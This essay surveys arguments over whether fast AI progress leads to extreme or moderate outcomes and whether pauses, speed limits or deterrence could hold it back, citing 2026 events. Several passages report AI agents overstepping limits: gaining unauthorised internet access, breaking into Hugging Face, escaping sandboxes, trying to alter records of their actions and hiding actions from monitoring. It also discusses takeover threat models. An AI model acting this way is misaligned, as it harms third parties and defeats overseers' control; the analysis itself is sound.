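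The disagreement depends largely on whether the lag between projects shrinks as progress speeds up. If a rival always needs six months to catch up, faster progress turns a 1.4-fold advantage into a 64-fold one. But if copying speeds up as much as everything else, the lag shrinks from six months to two weeks and the advantage stays at 1.4-fold. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four months. That lag is short at the present pace of progress, but nobody knows how it would change if progress were much faster. AI could shorten it by helping rivals work out what the leader had done, or the leader could lengthen it by keeping its best models for its own research, so that rivals had nothing to copy. Laboratories that do learn from each other may speed up as a group, as in Burtsev's model, and stay roughly equal while everyone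 else falls behind.

A lead also shrinks when the leader reaches a ceiling. A rival six months behind on the same path reaches that ceiling six months later, and the 64-fold advantage is gone. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can turn it into lasting power within about six months. Cyberattacks on rivals might be fast enough, but building factories and armies would usually take longer. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, however, an acceleration may stop at a level that depends on the system that began it, its training data or its type of hardware. If the leader's ceiling is higher than its rival's, a gap will remain after both have reached their ceilings.

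### Less time to learn from weaker systems

People usually learn to manage a technology from accidents with its early versions. Suppose ten generations of AI separate current systems from ones that could cause a catastrophe. If each generation takes a year, regulators and safety researchers have ten years to study smaller failures. If each takes a month, they have ten months, which is less time than many governments need to hold an inquiry and pass a law.

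*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, suggests that researchers think more about losing control of AI than about decisive leads. The fear that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17 interviews, and concentration of power in 6. Most participants saw serious risks in automating AI research, though a group of mostly academics had little concern about them.

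Faster AI progress would matter less if defences sped up too. Chan and colleagues think this could happen in computer security, where attackers and defenders both work in software, but they are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time. A model that can help design a virus might also arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

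Jobs and institutions present a similar difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the cost of economic change may rise with its speed, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports grew quickly in the early 2000s. A worker can retrain for one new occupation in five years more easily than for five. Political leaders might also gain a temporary surge of power from new technology and use it to capture institutions before courts or legislatures could adapt.

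Whether lost time is disastrous therefore depends on how much more defences rely on slow physical and political work than threats do, which probably differs between fields. The argument about lost time also supports a less extreme conclusion than the argument about leads, because a society that adapts too slowly might suffer a terrible pandemic or mass unemployment and still recover. For lost time to produce only extreme results, at least one early mistake would have to be irreversible.

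### Flaws that pass from one system to the next

Loss of control over AI is the most common candidate for an irreversible mistake. If AI systems design and train their successors, a system with aims its developers didn't intend could pass them on, either deliberately or because nobody corrected the error.

A simple calculation shows why correction matters. Suppose that each new generation has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a serious flaw in its aims, and that a flaw, once acquired, passes to every later generation. After 20 generations, the chance that the current system has a flaw is 64 per cent. If developers instead catch and remove half of any flaws before training each new generation, the chance levels off at about 10 per cent. These rates are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on their exact values, because without correction the chance of a flaw keeps rising towards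 certainty.

People who expect all-or-nothing results think that correction stops working once AI is capable enough. A system that understands how its developers test it could behave well during the tests, and a system that can act outside its developers' computers could prevent them from retraining it. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a point of no return, after which people could not regain control if they lost it. In the calculation, the correction rate would fall from a half to zero, and the system would keep whatever aims it had at that moment.

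This is also why they expect a very good or a very bad result. A superintelligence could pursue almost any aim, and most aims are easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computers. It would have little reason to leave people what they need unless its aims included human welfare, and if they included it in the right way, it could cure diseases and end poverty. Greater ability makes either result more extreme and harder for people to change.

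The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 gives some evidence on the early part of this argument. As Chan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents set up a shared message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. So AI systems can already act together against their developers' instructions. But OpenAI lost control only for a while before it detected and contained the agents, and outside researchers could reconstruct much of what happened. On the all-or-nothing view, developers won't be able to regain control of much more capable systems. The incident can't settle whether that is true, because these agents were not much more capable than the people investigating them.

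The two sides therefore disagree on two questions. The first is whether people, perhaps with help from AI systems they trust, can find and fix flaws in a system more capable than they are. The second is whether one set of aims would dominate. If many AI systems with different aims worked for many owners, the result could be a mixture, as it is with human institutions. Copying between laboratories makes the second question harder to judge, because it keeps the laboratories nearly equal in power, but those that use the same training methods may also produce systems with the same flaw.

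### Why a balance might not last

In a moderate result, people would remain in charge and use AI systems somewhat weaker than the best ones possible, and no company or country would dominate. Those who expect extreme results usually accept that this could happen for a while, but they doubt that it would last. Any project could gain an advantage by building a stronger system, and only one would have to do so for the moderate situation to end.

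Suppose that ten projects could each upset the balance, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so every year. The balance would then have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving any single year, but only about a 0.7 per cent chance (0.99^500) of surviving 50 years.

The result depends on the risk staying constant. If people learn from near misses and the risk halves every decade, the chance that the balance survives 50 years is about 14 per cent, and the chance that it lasts for ever is nearly as high, about 13 per cent. A starting risk ten times lower would raise the chance of lasting for ever to about 82 per cent. So "it only has to fail once" is a strong argument against a balance that people never improve, but it is much weaker if the balance becomes safer with time. Better algorithms tend to raise the risk, because they reduce the number of chips that a project needs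 to build something dangerous.

Extreme outcomes are supposed to last longer because they remove the causes of change. Bostrom points out that when one state adopts ruinous policies, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its citizens can see a better example abroad. A singleton has no neighbours, so it would face none of these pressures. If it also had good enough surveillance and methods of controlling people's minds, Bostrom thought it "might be perpetually stable".

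Human regimes also end because rulers die, successors disagree and soldiers refuse orders. AI could weaken each of these causes. Chan and colleagues note that a government that automates its main functions needs the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argued in a 2025 essay on persistent path-dependence that AI systems could also preserve an institution's goals. Today, each generation of judges reinterprets a constitution, but identical copies of one AI system, regularly checked for errors, could apply the same interpretation for thousands of years.

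No regime in history has come close to being permanent, but this is weak evidence against permanence if AI removes what ended past regimes. The argument for permanence has to assume that AI removes every important cause of their end. A singleton would still contain new generations of AI systems, and possibly colonies so distant that orders take years to arrive. It would also face circumstances its founders had not foreseen, where even faithful copies of their values might give no clear answer. People who think permanent arrangements are likely believe a sufficiently capable system could anticipate such problems, while sceptics think a complicated society will always change in ways nobody planned.

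### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case for moderate results in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large changes spread over decades. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate processes. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise, and regulators have to decide what to allow.

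Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electric power. Factory owners gained little when they just replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned factories around many small motors, trained workers differently and reorganised production. Knowing more about electricity would not have sped this up much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in fields such as medicine, where errors can do serious harm.

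The delay matters even if AI is very good at its own part of the work. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for design and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes design a hundred times faster, the drug still takes just over eight years. Chan and colleagues, who are worried about an explosion, agree that experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation might prevent even superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technological progress.

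So far, the economic evidence fits slow adoption better than sudden transformation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published in 2026, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Executives may be poor at predicting a technology that is changing this quickly, but their answers show how far the use of AI models can lag behind their abilities.

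Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system may be very good at solving problems and still have access only to what people give it. Companies can limit its permissions, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other machinery and software. They also have commercial reasons to do so, since a system that often does the wrong thing is a bad product. On this view, people adjust their control continually and at many points, rather than keeping or losing it all at once.

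There are two good replies. First, an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals and factories to change. The whole acceleration could happen inside a few companies that are unusually willing to adopt their own products, while the rest of the economy barely changed. Second, some harms don't depend on the victim choosing to use an AI system. Hugging Face, for example, did not decide to let OpenAI's agents into its systems.

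The dispute is therefore mainly about whether advanced AI could have large effects before people authorise them. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case on benefits and ordinary economic growth, which depend on many organisations choosing to take part. Their case is weaker on cyberattacks, sabotage and the seizure of power by a small group. Slow adoption could even make these threats worse if it delayed the use of AI in defence more than in attack.

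### Extreme in some fields and ordinary in others

Cunningham and colleagues think any near-term acceleration is more likely to be confined to tasks that a computer can check. They imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. This outcome would fit neither a moderate forecast nor an extreme one.

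An AI with such uneven abilities would find it harder to dominate the world than the superintelligence in Bostrom's argument. To hold power over an unwilling population, it would need to be good at persuasion, military planning and managing supply chains, which it can't practise millions of times with an automatic score. Society would also get a warning, since people would see AI surpass humans at mathematics some time before it did so at politics.

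But computer security also contains many tasks that a machine can check, such as whether an attack gained access. A narrow acceleration could therefore produce dangerous cyber capabilities early, and Chan and colleagues mention cyberspace as a place where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. A country that could disable its rivals' communications and weapons might not need superhuman political skill to overpower them. Narrow progress is less reassuring if power over computer systems is enough to gain power over everything else, or if progress in checkable tasks soon spreads to other tasks.

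### Survivable but mediocre futures

People who argue that the result will be either very good or very bad usually count survival with human control as the good outcome. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse dispute this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, people would have to quickly decide many things besides how to control AI, including who owns resources in space, what legal status digital minds should have, and how to prevent a small group from taking power. A society could handle some of these decisions well and others badly.

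Forethought's *Better Futures* essays (2025), written by MacAskill and in some cases co-written with Moorhouse, develop the point by distinguishing surviving from flourishing. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that if it does, its future will be worth 10 per cent of the best it could achieve. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would add 2 percentage points, while making the surviving futures as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 72. With these illustrative figures, most of the expected loss comes from futures in which humanity survives but does much less well than it could.

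They think a mediocre future is likely because one serious moral mistake could lose most of the value. For example, a rich and peaceful society might create trillions of digital minds that can suffer and treat them as property. Past societies that thought well of themselves accepted slavery, so good intentions and prosperity are not much protection. The value of the future may also depend on several factors multiplied together rather than added. If a society achieves 60 per cent of what is possible on each of five equally weighted factors, adding them gives 60 per cent of the best result, while multiplying them gives about 8 per cent.

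This reverses the narrow-window argument. Yudkowsky thought that moderate speeds were a small target between very slow and very fast, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a nearly ideal future is a small target and that most futures in which people survive miss it. Someone who disagrees could deny that value works like a product of several factors, or expect people to recognise and correct their mistakes, with AI helping them to reason better. The second reply depends on institutions still being able to change. If early arrangements become permanent, a society could get stuck with a mediocre future as easily as with a terrible one.

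If they are right, fast progress doesn't guarantee a very good or very bad result. But a future that is mediocre in their sense need not be one in which the world changes at a manageable pace. They measure it against the best future humanity could achieve, which may be enormously better than the present. A civilisation that had abolished disease and settled other planets could reach only a tenth of that standard and still look extreme to anyone alive in 2026.

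## Whether people could hold AI progress at an intermediate point

Even if feedback in AI research tends to either fade or run away, people could choose to hold progress at an intermediate point. Just as operators hold a reactor at its threshold, governments or companies might slow AI research when it sped up, or stop it at a level they considered safe. Hastings-Woodhouse argued in 2025 that an intelligence explosion is far more likely if companies decide to automate AI research, and that they don't have to automate it. The usual reply is that somebody would soon break any halt.

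### Why a halt might not last

A halt works only while everyone who could continue takes part. Suppose two companies have equally good algorithms and one of them stops for a year. At the average pace of progress since GPT-2, the other company's algorithms would be 2.5 times as efficient by the end of the year, or more if progress is accelerating. Both companies might prefer that neither continue, but each does better by continuing if the other stops. In the public letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

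How much a rival gains from a slowdown depends on whether it can advance without a leader to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. They follow by learning from the outputs of American models, reusing methods that others have tested, and sometimes benefiting from stolen secrets. If American laboratories slowed down, there would be less to copy, so ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. That prediction is plausible for a slowdown of some months. If American laboratories stopped at a fixed level indefinitely, Chinese ones could still pass them eventually.

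Nobody can withdraw a method once it is public, or a model once people have downloaded it. Since freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones, a halt that covered only the leading companies could let others catch up fairly soon.

Chips also accumulate during a halt. If the world's stock kept growing at its recent rate, it would be about 11 times as large after two years without large training runs. If researchers also kept improving algorithms 2.5-fold a year, the first run after the halt could use about 68 times as much effective compute as one just before it. Progress that would have come in several steps, with time to learn from each, might then come in one. This is a good argument against ending a halt abruptly, but a weaker one against starting it. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and regulators could raise the permitted size of training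 runs gradually.

Finally, better algorithms let more people reach any given level of capability. If a dangerous system needs a billion dollars' worth of computing today, and algorithms keep improving at the same 2.5-fold yearly rate, it would need about ten million dollars' worth after five years, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more organisations could afford that. Governments could try to stop research on algorithms as well, but they would have to police ideas and small experiments, which are much harder to find than data centres.

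Competition puts pressure on a halt from the first month, while falling compute needs take years to put a dangerous system within many people's reach. A halt of a year or two is therefore much easier to maintain than a permanent one.

### What could hold it in place

Very few companies train the largest models, and they rely on a handful of chip designers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. A frontier training run also needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Governments could count chips, track where they go, and send inspectors to a fairly short list of sites.

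Inspectors who only count chips can't tell whether a company is training a new model or serving customers, so they also need to see what happens inside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies to give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that evaluators have not received everything the promise implied, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

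The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. Even with limited access, they found several weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the repairs. If evaluators discover that a company is breaking a limit, someone else must have the power to make it stop.

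### Speed limits and stopping points

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions two kinds of limit on AI progress. A cap on monthly capability gains would keep progress at a steady, moderate pace. For algorithmic efficiency, a cap of 8 per cent a month would match the average since GPT-2. Enforced pauses at set levels would instead hold AI at a moderate capability level, at least for a while. Amodei favours a version of these pauses, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, in which a model that reached a defined threshold could advance or go into use only after its developer had shown that it had specific safety properties.

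Both kinds of limit require a measure of capability. Compute is easy to count, but models would keep improving under a fixed limit on training compute as algorithms improved. Regulators would have to cut the limit by 60 per cent a year to offset a 2.5-fold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. Amodei therefore prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, which an expert agency would set. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for these thresholds.

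Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limiting AI progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), he wants companies to agree not to pass a set score until they can understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. He concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore build more capable AI while staying within the limit, and it might concentrate on those techniques.

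In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei also proposed a speed limit on AI improving AI. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. This would set a legal minimum time between generations. To estimate the possible effect, suppose that each new model doubles efficiency and that a new one would arrive every month without the wait.

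| Waiting period | New models a year | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| 14 days | 8.2 | about 300-fold |
| 60 days | 4.0 | about 16-fold |
| 90 days | 3.0 | about 8-fold |

The longer waits slow progress enormously, but even a 90-day wait allows much faster progress than the average since GPT-2. The calculation may also overstate how much the proposal would slow progress, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait and might achieve more than one doubling per cycle. A company could also divide a large improvement into small ones, so that no single model counted as much more capable.

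For now, Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once self-improvement takes off, it would take six more generations of Claude models to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By that standard, the proposed law might provide about enough time, but Anthropic's voluntary version would not.

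### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a halt that would depend more on threats than on trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state has good reason to stop a rival from using self-improving AI to gain dominance, because the state would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. The state could spy on the project, secretly sabotage a training run, attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every major power expects the others to do this, none can expect its own bid for dominance to succeed.

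"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects. It calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To reduce the risk of a wider war, it recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. If the threat worked, it would address the main weakness of a voluntary halt, which is that a rival can gain by continuing.

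The main criticism of relying on sabotage is that states couldn't tell when to act. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before a rival's AI research accelerates out of control, and that acceleration could happen in software, inside a data centre that looks unchanged from outside. A state might strike too early and start a war over ordinary research, or strike too late to achieve anything. Even successful sabotage might only briefly delay a rival that had copies of its models and methods elsewhere.

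Defenders of the scheme reply that large AI projects are hard to keep secret because they employ thousands of people, depend on outside suppliers and are attractive targets for spies. They also argue that a state doesn't need to know exactly where the danger begins, since a rival that is unsure how much the state would tolerate has a reason to stay well short of that point.

This reply is fairly convincing for slow projects in a few enormous data centres. It becomes less convincing as cycles shorten and compute needs fall, and even developers can be slow to learn what their own systems are doing. According to OpenAI's report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that they were probably responsible until 20 July. A foreign intelligence service would have had less information. It might also have mistaken such an attack for deliberate sabotage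 by the other side, a risk the scheme would have to accept.

### Pledges and accords in 2026

In February Anthropic gave up one of the few standing commitments to halt development. Its earlier safety policy had promised a pause if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what rivals did. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely fits the argument from competition, since the company withdrew the pledge as the race got faster.

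The *Pacing the Frontier* letter appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, later rising to 1,386, from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They thought these tools did not exist, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory said that the plan works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

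Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress. Hastings-Woodhouse had read one of Amodei's earlier essays as welcoming AI that improves AI, because it could give the United States a lasting advantage over China. Amodei now wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. Besides the evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so the companies would probably need an exemption.

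Major developers supported his call to slow frontier development, while policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help enforce a limit on capability if someone set one.

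The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the two governments, except that the US prefers the term "super intelligence". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before a further meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should also help the two countries share ways of testing advanced models.

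According to Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at that meeting that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement recorded this agreement. Trump said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for an attack, which would make any system of deterrence safer, but it wouldn't restrain either side's research. The American–Soviet hotline of 1963 came nine years before the first agreement to limit the two countries' missiles. Talks of this kind can therefore lead to real limits, but AI could advance a long way in nine years.

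By the end of November, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed some limit on how AI develops. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also describes continuing to build smarter AI as imperative, so the ceiling it proposes is presumably well above present systems.

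Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz points out that these are separate claims, and asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If the leading companies would refuse a pause even when everybody else agreed, competition is not the only obstacle to maintaining one.

### Pauses by single companies

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), one kind of training stopped for two weeks, and the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a later stage of training in which a model learns from the results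 of its attempts) stayed on hold until 28 August.

In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's software, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened restrictions on internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

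Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their security and alignment. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better protection against misuse. The release pause doesn't slow the feedback loop by itself, since a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

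These decisions count against the claim that competition makes every pause impossible. Two leading companies stopped or delayed some of their most valuable work, and neither collapsed. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and the price was up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but there was no sell-off that morning.

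The pauses also gave up little progress compared with a lasting halt. At a rate of 2.5-fold a year, algorithms improve by about 3 per cent in 11 days and about 11 per cent in six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that pauses for less time than its lead can restart before a rival overtakes it. None of these companies has yet had to decide whether to stay paused while competitors overtook it.

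OpenAI also had an obvious way to end its pauses, since it could repair a fault, test the repair and resume when it was satisfied. A company that stopped because its models had reached a dangerous level of capability might have nothing to repair, and the pressure to restart would grow each month. No company in 2026 stopped at a capability level and stayed there. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the pauses hadn't kept AI from speeding up research either.

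A stronger test would be for several competitors to stop at the same level, with outsiders checking, and to stay there longer than the time that usually separates them. By early December 2026 that had not happened. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January. If it does while its rivals continue training, it will begin to face the disadvantage that a lasting halt would impose.
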